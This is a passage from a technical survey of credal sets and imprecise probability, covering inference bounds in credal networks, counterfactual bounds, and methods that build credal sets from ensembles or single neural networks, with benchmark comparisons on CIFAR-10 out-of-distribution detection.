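Linear programming can produce outer intervals. Each unknown probability becomes a variable in the program, and a new variable replaces each product of unknowns, with linear constraints that keep it close to the product. In the two-node example, $(0.4 - P(a))(0.9 - P(b \mid a))$ cannot be negative, so the product $P(a)P(b \mid a)$ must be at least $0.9P(a) + 0.4P(b \mid a) - 0.36$. If the resulting interval is too wide, the program splits the range of one unknown and solves each half. Cozman and colleagues tested this method on random tables for Alarm, a 37-variable network for medical diagnosis.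 When each variable had three values, a faster method based on interval messages confined the exact answer to a range of 22.3% on average, and linear programming cut this to 2.6%. A few of these networks remained unsolved after an hour.

The search can also be written as an integer program, in which zero-one variables select a corner of each credal set. More recently, *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (2022) translated the network into a graph of additions and multiplications and relaxed constraints on its parameters to obtain guaranteed bounds.

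ApproxLP, a popular local search algorithm, fixes every table except one, which makes the query a linear program in the remaining table. The algorithm solves it, moves to another table and stops when changing any single table no longer improves the answer. Every step uses a member of the credal set, so the computed interval lies within the exact one. It may be too narrow because the search can stop before reaching the true extreme.

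For binary networks with loops, Cozman and colleagues compared two extensions of 2U. The first cuts the loops in many different ways, runs 2U on each resulting polytree and intersects the intervals, all of which contain the exact one. Its mean square error was 5% on a 20-variable network called Pyramid and 7.2% on a binary version of Alarm. The second runs 2U as if there were no loops and repeats the updates until the messages converge. Its error was 1.3% on both networks, and it took less than a second on Alarm with a Pentium computer, but its interval is not guaranteed to contain the exact one.

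The bounds can be too wide to be useful even when they are exact. In a small burglary network, Cozman and colleagues put the probability of a burglary in [0.001, 0.01] and that of an earthquake in [0.01, 0.1]. For a resident of Los Angeles, the resulting probability of an alarm was in [0.003, 0.118], and in [0.201, 0.208] after an earthquake. They consider these intervals small and attribute this to the independence assumptions. The second interval is narrow, but the upper end of the first is about 40 times its lower end, a difference that would matter when pricing insurance.

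### Comparing algorithms on the same networks

*CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) is a collection of 378 randomly generated credal networks with exact answers, so that researchers can compare algorithms on the same problems. The networks have at most ten nodes, two or three values per variable, and two to six vertices per credal set.

They used it to test a simple way of limiting the number of corners. Whenever an intermediate set has more than $k$ corners, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the two closest with their midpoint until $k$ remain. The midpoints lie inside the original set, so this method also gives inner intervals.

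| Method | Root mean square error | Speed relative to the exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times faster |
| At most 10 corners | 0.0011 | 87 times faster |
| At most 5 corners | 0.0045 | 147 times faster |

Limiting the corners was faster and more accurate than ApproxLP. All the errors are small compared with the width of a typical interval, so the hardness results are not much of an obstacle on networks like these. But the benchmark provides little evidence about large networks, because it includes only those that the exact algorithm could solve quickly. The average error can also be small even if an inner interval is badly wrong on a rare query.

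In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) sought a fast method whose probability intervals are never narrower than the exact ones. They represent each interval with a mass function, which assigns probability to sets of values as well as to single values. In the two-node example, infection gets a mass of 0.3, no infection gets 0.6, and the set containing both gets the remaining 0.1. The method multiplies the lower probabilities of a positive test across all the values in a set, so this set contributes 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.008 to the lower bound. The lower bound is therefore 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.008 = 0.308, slightly below the exact 0.31. The upper bound is 0.482, slightly above the exact 0.48.

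They proved that in a chain, where each variable has a single parent and a single child, one standard choice of mass function always gives an interval that contains the exact interval. Other choices can fail to do this. In one example, a different mass function that matches the same input intervals gives a lower bound of 0.54, which is above the exact value of 0.52.

The guaranteed intervals become wider relative to the exact ones as the number of values per variable grows. On random two-node networks, the standard version widened the interval by 19% on average with two values per variable, 49% with five and 60% with eight. Optimising the mass function for each query reduced the last figure to 32%. Along longer chains with five values per variable, the intervals became twice as wide as the exact ones. Chains made a good test because their exact bounds are easy to compute, but the approximation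 is therefore not needed for them. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be practical, except with binary variables or the optimised mass functions, and leave open whether these do well on more complex graphs.

### Counterfactual questions

Credal networks can also answer causal questions that data only partly determine. A structural causal model has observed and hidden variables, and each observed variable is a fixed function of its parents. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) showed that the observed data impose linear constraints on the probabilities of the hidden variables. The distributions that satisfy these constraints form a credal set, so the causal model becomes a credal network and existing algorithms can bound the answer to a causal query.

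Consider a large randomised trial in which 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. The hidden variable is the patient's type. Some patients always recover, some never do, some recover only with the treatment and some only without it. The trial tells us that

$$P(\text{always}) + P(\text{only with}) = 0.7, \qquad P(\text{always}) + P(\text{only without}) = 0.4.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the average benefit of treatment, exactly 0.3. Causal researchers call such a query identifiable. If a patient received the treatment and recovered, the probability that they would have recovered without it is $P(\text{always})/0.7$. The equations allow $P(\text{always})$ to be anything from 0.1 to 0.4, so this probability lies between 0.14 and 0.57.

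Unlike the intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model, this one will not shrink with a larger trial. Each patient is either treated or untreated, so a trial of any size cannot show how often the same person would recover both with and without treatment. Narrowing the interval requires a different kind of information. For example, evidence that the treatment never prevents a recovery would set $P(\text{only without})$ to zero and make the answer 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

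Zaffalon and colleagues report that approximate algorithms for credal networks can handle causal problems of realistic size. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) shows that computing exact bounds is NP-hard even when the causal graph is a polytree. The paper's alternative method starts from many random distributions for the hidden variables and adjusts each one until it fits the data. In the trial, different starts would end at different values of $P(\text{always})$ between 0.1 and 0.4. The range of these values lies inside the exact bounds, so it can understate how much the data leave undetermined.

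### Credal sum-product networks

Another way to avoid the hardness results is to choose a model with fast inference. A sum-product network computes probabilities with a graph of simple operations. The leaves indicate the values of single variables, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages. One pass from the leaves to the root gives the probability of an observation. The graph describes a calculation rather than the dependence between variables, so it is harder to interpret than a Bayesian network.

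In *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017) replaced the weights at each sum node with a credal set, to detect predictions that are unreliable or overconfident. To bound the probability of an observation, the algorithm evaluates the network as usual but takes the smallest or largest weighted average at each sum node. They obtained the credal sets by contaminating the weights $w$ learned from data. Each set contains every $(1-\varepsilon)w + \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is any choice of weights for that node and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The robustness of a prediction is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the predicted class remains the most probable under all the allowed weights.

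Two predictions with the same probability can differ in robustness. Suppose the root averages two components with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and only these weights can change. For one input, the first component gives the observed features a joint probability of 0.20 with class A and 0.05 with class B. The second gives 0.05 and 0.15. The weighted averages are 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B, so the probability of A given the features is 0.61. The classes tie when the first weight falls to 0.4, which contamination allows once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3. For another input, both components give 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B. The probability of A is again 0.61, but no change in the weights can alter the prediction.

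Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018), in *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, used this measure to decide when one classifier should pass a case to another. They found it could separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones. De Wit, de Campos and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness in Sum-Product Networks with Continuous and Categorical Data*, extended the measure to continuous variables and applied it to fraud in online purchases.

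Using a single $\varepsilon$ for the whole network treats a weight estimated from ten examples like one estimated from ten thousand. The imprecise Dirichlet model avoids this problem because its intervals come from contaminating the observed frequencies with $\varepsilon = s/(n+s)$. For $s = 1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.091 after ten examples and 0.0001 after ten thousand.

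## Credal sets built from several neural networks

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) uses counts, which are useful only if the same combinations of feature values recur. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a new image will almost never match any of the 50,000 training images exactly, so intervals based on matching examples would almost always be [0, 1] for every class. A neural network avoids the need for exact matches by applying the same weights to every input, but it has no equivalent of the number of training examples behind a particular prediction.

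The closest equivalent of the IDM would be to update a set of priors over the weights, but with millions of weights, no simple formula gives the smallest and largest predictions. *Learning Sets of Probabilities Through Ensemble Methods* observes that making an existing learning algorithm imprecise is usually too hard computationally, except for simple models such as decision trees and naive Bayes. Instead, it proposes estimating credal sets from the outputs of an ensemble. The methods in this section do the same with neural networks and differ mainly in what makes the networks disagree.

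| Method | What differs between the networks | Credal set | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | Random start | Interval | None |
| Credal ensembling | Random start | Hull, without outliers | None |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | Prior over the weights | Hull | One Bayesian network per prior |
| Relative-likelihood method | Fit to the training data, class favoured at the start | Interval | 7% |
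| CreDRO | Assumed shift between training and test data | Interval | 5% |

The last column compares each method with an ordinary deep ensemble of the same size. The percentages come from *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for which Wang, Faza and colleagues trained five networks per method on CIFAR-10. The ordinary ensemble took 6,260 seconds on one GPU.

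### The credal wrapper

The simplest construction uses an already trained ensemble. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) takes the smallest and largest probability that the networks give each class, which produces the interval credal set of the running example. The same calculation works for several predictions sampled from one Bayesian neural network.

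A user who needs a single distribution can take the intersection probability. It moves every class the same fraction $\beta$ of the way from its lower bound $l_k$ to its upper bound $u_k$, and the requirement that the results sum to 1 fixes $\beta$:

$$p^*_k = l_k + \beta\,(u_k - l_k), \qquad \beta = \frac{1 - \sum_k l_k}{\sum_k (u_k - l_k)}.$$

For the three networks, the lower bounds add up to 0.68 and the interval widths to 0.72, so $\beta$ = 0.32/0.72 = 0.44. The intersection probability is about (0.52, 0.29, 0.19), close to the networks' average of (0.527, 0.307, 0.167).

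Wang and colleagues argue that nothing justifies treating one class's interval differently from another's. The obvious alternatives have faults. The midpoints of the intervals, (0.54, 0.30, 0.20), add up to 1.04 instead of 1, and rescaling the upper or lower bounds to sum to 1 can give values outside the intervals. The average has neither fault, but Wang and colleagues object that it does not use the bounds.

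The choice between the average and the intersection probability matters most when one network disagrees with the rest. If we add the outlying fourth network from the first section, (0.10, 0.10, 0.80), the average still puts A first, with 0.42 against 0.33 for C. The intersection probability becomes (0.36, 0.23, 0.41), so a single network changes the prediction to C. Wang and colleagues worry about averages that are confidently wrong when only a minority of networks is right. The intersection probability would help in that case, but it would do just as much harm if the fourth network were wrong. In their experiments with artificially corrupted CIFAR images, the intersection probability was better calibrated than the average.

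They also tested the wrapper on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks. Their epistemic uncertainty score for a credal set was the largest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the smallest. For the ordinary ensemble, it was the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the networks' predictions. Switching to the credal score while keeping the same networks raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.938 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, and from 0.738 to 0.802 for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from SVHN.

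Part of this gain comes from a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the entropy of the average prediction reached 0.948, higher than the credal epistemic score. The largest entropy in the credal set scored highest, at 0.954, so the wrapper improved on the best ordinary score by 0.006.

The wrapper requires no extra training, but computing the two entropies means solving two optimisation problems for every input. When there are many classes, Wang and colleagues keep the most probable ones and merge the rest into one, which reduces ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 50.

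### Dropping the outliers

Credal ensembling, the trimmed hull that an earlier section applied to random forests, also works on an ensemble of trained neural networks. In the running example, network 1 is farthest from the average, at a squared distance of 0.046, compared with 0.039 for network 3 and 0.014 for network 2. Dropping network 1 leaves a line segment between the other two networks' outputs, so the upper probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

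If the outlying fourth network were added, the method would drop it first and return the original triangle. This is desirable if the network trained badly, but if it found a different and equally good explanation of the training data, dropping it discards the best evidence of epistemic uncertainty. The network's distance from the centre does not show which of the two happened.

Whether to drop ensemble members depends on the task. For the random forests in the earlier section, keeping all 100 trees ruined the set-valued predictions. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, found the opposite for out-of-distribution detection with 20 neural networks trained on CIFAR-10. Keeping all 20 gave an AUROC of 0.955 against SVHN, and dropping 90% of them gave 0.921. Every extra class that an outlier adds makes a set-valued prediction worse, but outliers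 can improve an uncertainty score if they are more common on unfamiliar images. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) accordingly keeps all ten networks in each ensemble.

### What an ordinary ensemble misses

The credal wrapper and credal ensembling both measure how much retraining the network from a different random initialization would change its prediction. This variation is only a small part of epistemic uncertainty, since all the networks may make the same mistake.

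Even the uncertainty due to random starts is hard to capture with a few networks. Suppose $n$ networks produce an interval for the probability of class A. Another network trained in the same way is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$ outputs, so its probability for A falls outside the interval with probability $2/(n+1)$. This is 1/2 for three networks, 1/3 for five and about 1/10 for 20. The extra area of the interval credal set comes from treating the classes separately and does not correspond to models the ensemble missed.

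Löhr and colleagues add that the members of an ordinary ensemble cluster around the best-fitting model because training pushes them all towards it. The ensemble therefore rarely includes the many other networks that would fit the data nearly as well. The remaining three methods are designed to find such networks by changing the prior, the stopping point or the training objective.

### One Bayesian network per prior

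Credal Bayesian deep learning is the most direct successor to the IDM. It chooses several priors over the weights, trains a Bayesian neural network for each by variational inference, samples predictions from the resulting posteriors and takes their hull. The width of this hull should show how much the prediction depends on the prior. Averaging many samples from each posterior would isolate this dependence. With a single sample from each, the width also reflects random variation within the posteriors.

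The IDM uses every prior of a given strength, while credal Bayesian deep learning can practically use only a few. The user has to choose them, but few people have a good basis for choosing the prior mean of an individual network weight. Löhr and colleagues tested a version with 20 randomly chosen priors, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 0.1 and 2.

That test is weak evidence about the method. No code was available, so Löhr and colleagues implemented it from the published description and drew one sample per network. Variational inference minimises the loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and they multiplied the penalty by $10^{-7}$. If the loss is an average over examples, the textbook multiplier for CIFAR-10 is 1/50,000, which is 200 times larger. The priors may therefore have had little influence on the trained networks, and the low scores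 reported below may be due more to the implementation than to the method.

Training also takes a lot of memory and computation. A variational network typically stores a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. The method also needs a separate network for each prior. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues ran out of memory on a single A100 GPU when they tried to train just one Bayesian ResNet-50 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

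### Training to different levels of plausibility

The relative-likelihood method replaces the prior with a direct test of how well a model explains the data. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the product of the probabilities it gives to the training labels, and its relative likelihood is

$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')}.$$

A model counts as plausible if $\gamma(h)$ is at least a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The credal set for an input comes from the predictions of all plausible models.

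For example, if a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, the best-fitting bias is 0.6, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ the plausible biases run from 0.53 to 0.67. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so this set excludes it, but a threshold of 0.8 would include it. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the interval for $\alpha = 0.9$ narrows to [0.593, 0.607]. A hundred times as much data makes the interval only ten times narrower, so it shrinks more slowly than an IDM interval.

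No computer can list all the plausible networks, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set in three steps:

1. They train one network as well as possible and treat it as the best-fitting model.
2. They give each of the other networks a different target between $\alpha$ and 1. With five networks and $\alpha = 0.8$, the other four stop training when their relative likelihoods reach 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.
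3. They start each network with a strong bias towards one class, by adding 100 to that class's score before the scores become probabilities.

With three classes, three biased networks start at the three corners of the triangle of distributions, so their credal set initially contains every distribution. The set shrinks during training, much as an IDM interval shrinks from [0, 1]. In an ordinary ensemble, by contrast, the untrained networks all output roughly equal probabilities, so the set starts small and grows as the networks learn.

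The experiments appear to apply the threshold $\alpha$ to the likelihood per image rather than to the likelihood of the whole training set, so it seems to lose its statistical meaning. Under the formal definition, $\alpha = 0.2$ allows at most a fivefold difference in the product of the probabilities over the 50,000 training images. That is a difference of only 0.00003 in the average log-likelihood per image, so any network within the threshold would fit the training images almost as well as the best one. However, at $\alpha = 0.2$, the least accurate of the 20 networks classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.5% for the best-fitting one. A network with 95% of the best likelihood per image has a relative likelihood of $0.95^{50{,}000}$, or about $10^{-1114}$, on the whole dataset, and the formal definition would exclude it. In practice, $\alpha$ is a tuning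 parameter that controls how incompletely trained the networks may be.

The best value of $\alpha$ depends on the purpose. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 raised the share of CIFAR-10 images whose credal set contained the distribution of human labels from 50% to 75%, but it cut the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN images from 0.948 to 0.582. Partly trained networks give different predictions for familiar images too, so these differences no longer identify the unfamiliar ones. Wang, Faza and colleagues object that the method offers no clear criterion for choosing $\alpha$.

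For OOD detection, the best setting was $\alpha = 1$. At this setting, every network trains until it fits about as well as the reference, so the method differs from an ordinary ensemble only in its biased starts. The plausibility levels are useful for making the set larger, but they did not improve OOD detection. On a three-class language task, the trade-off between the size of the sets and how often they contained the human label distribution stopped improving at around 20 networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) keeps the idea of relative likelihood but varies the outputs of a single trained network instead of training an ensemble.

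### Training for different amounts of shift

Wang and colleagues object that most credal sets for neural networks reflect the randomness of training, while users often worry that the data will change after training. Their method, CreDRO, trains each network under a different assumption about how much the data might change. DRO stands for distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible data distributions.

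Each network learns only from the share $\delta$ of images with the highest losses in each training batch, and the values of $\delta$ are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1 across the networks. With five networks and batches of 128 images, the first network learns from the 64 images with the highest losses, the next three from the top 80, 96 and 112, and the last from all 128. The credal set is the interval set around the five outputs.

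The average loss on the hardest share $\delta$ of the training data equals the highest average loss under any reweighting in which no example counts more than $1/\delta$ times its usual weight. With $\delta = 0.5$, training on this loss accounts for the possibility that any group of images could become up to twice as common. If 10% of a hospital's training images come from an old scanner and all of them fall in the hardest half, they make up 20% of the images the network is trained on.

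The theory covers only shifts that reweighting the training data can produce. Reweighting CIFAR-10 photographs cannot produce pictures of house numbers, so the theory does not explain why CreDRO should detect them. The width of its sets reflects sensitivity to which training examples receive the most weight, as well as the usual effect of random starts.

Wang and colleagues also tested raising the smallest share of each batch that a network trains on from 0.5 to 0.9, so the most extreme network ignored only the easiest tenth. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.914 at both ends and never fell below 0.912 in between. They present this as robustness to the choice of setting, and it does make CreDRO easy to use. But if the assumed amount of shift determined how informative the credal sets are, a change this large should have had some effect.

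Hard examples may be mislabelled. To test whether choosing them still helps when labels are wrong, Wang and colleagues changed 20% of the training labels at random and compared CreDRO with a variant that selected random images from each batch instead of the hardest. Choosing the hardest images still helped. CreDRO's AUROC against SVHN was 0.889, compared with 0.838 for the variant and 0.837 for the credal wrapper.

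### The methods on the same images

The main OOD experiments in the two papers use the same design. Each method trains 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and is tested on distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from those of five other datasets: house numbers (SVHN), scenes (Places365), objects from 100 other classes (CIFAR-100), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ImageNet. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three runs. The rows for CreDRO and the deep ensemble come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Löhr and colleagues. Credal deep ensembles consist of networks that output lower and upper probabilities directly.

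| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.889 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Credal ensembling, nothing dropped | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.949 | 0.888 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Credal deep ensembles | 0.943 | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.884 |
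| Relative likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.948 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| CreDRO | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.911 |

The relative-likelihood method performs almost the same as the credal wrapper, which needs no special training. The wrapper and credal ensembling with nothing dropped use the same kind of ensemble and differ only in the shape of the set, which is an interval set for the wrapper and a convex hull for credal ensembling. The interval set does slightly better than the hull on all five collections, and also does when both are built from CreDRO's networks. The hull also took about 2.5 times as long to score.

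CreDRO leads by a small margin in every comparison. With only five networks, it scored 0.966 against SVHN and between 0.898 and 0.951 on the other collections, roughly matching the wrapper's results with 20. CreDRO would therefore reach the wrapper's level of performance with almost three quarters less training computation.

Wang and colleagues also scored CreDRO's networks as an ordinary ensemble, without a credal set, which separates the effect of the training from that of the set. Against CIFAR-100, the four combinations were as follows:

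| | Ordinary score | Credal score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| CreDRO training | 0.916 | 0.925 |

Each change adds about 0.01 whether or not the other is present. The new training also raised the accuracy of the averaged prediction on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 96.4%, so some of the improvement may come from better networks rather than better-chosen disagreements. In an independent benchmark of selective prediction, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026, *probly*) similarly found that how the ensemble was built seemed to matter more than whether its output was a credal set.

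A medical experiment tested a shift closer to the kind CreDRO is designed for. Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise cancer in tissue images from three medical centres that used one brand of scanner, then tested them on images from two other centres with different scanners. CreDRO had a larger area under the accuracy-rejection curve than the deep ensemble. Credal deep ensembles did badly, with accuracy falling as they rejected more of the images they scored as uncertain.

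## Credal sets from a single neural network

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* reports that building credal sets from ten networks took ten times as much training as building them from one, and more than seven times as long on new images. People who use a large pretrained model often cannot retrain it even once. With several networks, the size of the credal set comes from differences between their predictions, so a single network needs another way to determine it. Some methods train the network to learn the size, while others, such as decalibration and CreWare, compute it after training from a network that outputs ordinary probabilities.

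### A lower and an upper output for each class

The networks in a credal deep ensemble learn the size themselves. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, gave the last layer two outputs per class, a midpoint $m_k$ and a half-length $h_k$ that cannot be negative. A function called interval softmax turns these into a lower and an upper probability:

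$$l_k = \frac{e^{m_k - h_k}}{e^{m_k - h_k} + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{m_j}}, \qquad u_k = \frac{e^{m_k + h_k}}{e^{m_k + h_k} + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{m_j}}.$$

Dividing the odds of class $k$ by $e^{h_k}$, where $h_k$ is the half-length, gives its lower bound, and multiplying them by $e^{h_k}$ gives its upper bound. Suppose the midpoints give the probabilities of network 2 in the running example, (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and every half-length is ln 2, or 0.69. Halving and doubling the odds then gives [0.33, 0.67] for A, [0.25, 0.57] for B and [0.05, 0.18] for C. The midpoint distribution always satisfies the bounds, so the interval credal set is never empty. Applying an ordinary softmax separately to the lower and upper ends would not work, because both results would sum to 1 and, unless they were identical, some class would have a lower bound above its upper bound.

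The training loss has two parts. One is the usual cross-entropy, $-\log_2 u_y$, where $y$ is the true class, averaged over every image in the batch. The other is $-\log_2 l_y$, averaged over only the fraction $\delta$ of images where it is highest, the same selection CreDRO uses. Wang and colleagues intended the upper bound to be optimistic about future data and the lower bound to be pessimistic, so that the gap between them would reflect how far the data might shift.

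The loss does not obviously have that effect. If A is the true class in the example, shrinking its half-length to zero changes the two losses from 0.58 and 1.58 bits to 1 bit each. The total falls from 2.17 to 2, so a narrow interval gives a lower loss for an image that counts in both parts. Wang and colleagues observed that the bounds collapsed to single values when $\delta$ was 1. With a smaller $\delta$, the easier images count only in the first part, which a wider interval always lowers. With the midpoints held fixed, the loss is therefore lower when intervals are wide on easy images and narrow on hard ones.

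Intervals can still be wide on unfamiliar images because their width also depends on the midpoints. A half-length of ln 2 gives [0.33, 0.67] around a probability of 0.5 but only [0.980, 0.995] around 0.99. An image whose predicted probabilities are far from 0 and 1 will therefore get wide intervals even if the half-lengths never change, so the width partly measures ordinary lack of confidence.

To combine several networks, Wang and colleagues first tighten each network's bounds to values that some distribution in its credal set attains, then average the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately. Averaging hides disagreement among the networks, as it does with the intervals of decision trees. If the three networks in the running example all had half-lengths of zero, the ensemble's credal set would be the single point (0.527, 0.307, 0.167).

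For the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, they trained 15 ResNet-50 networks of each kind with $\delta = 0.5$ and drew 15 different ensembles of five. The average AUROCs were as follows:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble | Credal deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.896 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.738 | 0.786 |
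| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.650 | 0.678 |

The credal networks performed best in every comparison, but the deep ensemble again used the weak epistemic score that had made the credal wrapper look better by comparison. They were also more accurate than the ensemble, by almost four percentage points on CIFAR-100, so part of the gain may come from better classification. In the previous section's comparison of 20 ResNet-18 networks, a reimplementation of credal deep ensembles did slightly worse against SVHN than the ordinary ensemble.

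The widths depend heavily on $\delta$. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.625 cut the average epistemic score (the largest entropy in the set minus the smallest) from 1.61 to 0.25 bits on SVHN and from 0.36 to 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The AUROC against Tiny ImageNet stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 for all values of $\delta$ tested. The order of the scores is therefore stable, but a user can't take a particular interval literally, because a small change in a training setting can shrink the sets several-fold.

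### Mass on sets of classes

A random-set network has outputs for sets of classes as well as for single classes. Its prediction is a mass function, which Sangalli and colleagues also used for approximate inference in credal networks. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues explain the idea in *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023) with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered. An observer who sees a covered face knows only that the result is 1 or 2. If the die is fair, the set {1, 2} has mass 1/3 and each of the other four faces has mass 1/6.

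In their three-class example, A has mass 0.5, C has 0.1 and the set {A, B} has 0.4. The belief in a set is the total mass of its subsets, which is used as the set's lower probability. Here it is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for {A, B}. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each set at least its lower probability. These distributions correspond to the different ways of dividing the 0.4 between A and B, and they form the line segment from (0.9, 0, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1).

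For a single prediction, the method splits the mass of each set equally among its classes. The result, called the pignistic probability, is the centre of the credal set. In the example it is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same as network 1's output in the running example. The mass function also shows that 0.4 of the probability could belong to either A or B.

The network outputs beliefs, and a formula converts them to masses:

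$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S \setminus T|}\, \mathrm{Bel}(T).$$

For {A, B}, this is the belief in the pair minus the beliefs in A and in B, or 0.9 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.4.

With 100 classes there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of classes, so Manchingal and colleagues use only the single-class sets and a limited number of larger ones. To choose the larger sets, they pass the training images through a trained ResNet-50, compress the resulting features to three dimensions and fit an ellipsoid around 95% of each class. They then keep the sets whose ellipsoids overlap most, measured by their shared volume divided by the total volume they cover, which is likely to select "cat or dog" before "cat or ship".

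This selection suits images that resemble two known classes, but not images that resemble none. A model represents complete ignorance by putting all the mass on the set of all classes, which is unlikely to be among the most overlapping sets. The selection also leaves out the empty set, which would represent "none of the known classes". *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that a network cannot learn to use the empty set when every training image belongs to a known class.

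The training target is a belief of 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for every other set, which corresponds to a mass of 1 on the true class alone. Suppose half of a large group of indistinguishable images are A and half are B. The beliefs that minimise cross-entropy are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for {A, B}, which leave no mass on the pair. A perfectly trained network would therefore output a single distribution. This is right when data are plentiful, but training on this target does not teach the network to put mass on larger sets when data are scarce. Larger sets receive mass only when the network's beliefs are not additive. For example, if it gives A a belief of 0.4, B 0.3 and {A, B} 0.9, the pair has a mass of 0.2.

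Manchingal and colleagues report that the random-set network had higher accuracy and better OOD detection than Bayesian networks and ensembles on several image datasets. They also found that the width of the credal set was much less correlated with the network's confidence than entropy was, which suggests that the failure of the outputs to add up provides information that confidence does not. In their example of two handwritten digits altered to mislead a classifier, a standard network misclassified the digits with 99.0% and 96.7% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 32.6% and 48.3%.

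*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to classifying nodes in graphs, such as papers in a citation network. A graph network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so a node can be unfamiliar because of its connections as well as its own features. Each node has a mass function, by default over all non-empty sets of classes, which avoids the selection problem when there are few classes. The loss penalises negative masses and masses that do not sum to 1, which the network could otherwise produce. The epistemic score is the width of the predicted class's interval, which would be 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the three-class example. On nine datasets, including two from autonomous driving, Woodley and colleagues report competitive accuracy and better OOD detection. An earlier credal method for graphs, by Tolloso and Bacciu, outputs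 probability intervals instead of masses.

### Shifting the logits of a trained network

Decalibration starts from a network that somebody has already trained. The network's logits are the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Decalibration adds a constant $t$ to the logit of one class for all images, which raises or lowers that class's probability everywhere, and checks how much worse the network then explains the training labels. The shift is allowed as long as

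$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(y_n \mid x_n;\, t)}{p(y_n \mid x_n;\, 0)} \;\geq\; \log \alpha,$$

which is the relative-likelihood condition from the previous section, applied to shifted versions of one network. The left side is a concave function of $t$, so the allowed shifts form an interval whose ends are easy to find. A ten-class problem requires 20 small optimisations, two per class. Shifting several logits at once would explore more alternatives, but the lower bounds would then be hard to compute.

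For a coin, the method gives the same interval as relative likelihood, because a shift can produce any bias. The shifts for a neural network, however, cover only a small part of what other plausible networks might predict.

A shift multiplies a class's odds by a constant, just as a half-length does in interval softmax. If the limit allows the odds of each class to halve or double, network 2's output gives the same three intervals as before. However, a half-length can vary from image to image, while decalibration applies the same shifts to every image. Two images with the same predicted probabilities therefore always get the same credal set, even if one resembles thousands of training images and the other none. Likewise, the two coins from the first section would get the same credal set if a network output 1/2 for both.

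The OOD results reflect this limitation. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

| $\alpha$ | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.868 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.854 |
| 0.8 | 0.744 | 0.720 |
| 0.6 | 0.415 | 0.440 |
| 0.4 | 0.303 | 0.335 |
| Credal wrapper, 20 networks | 0.957 | 0.916 |

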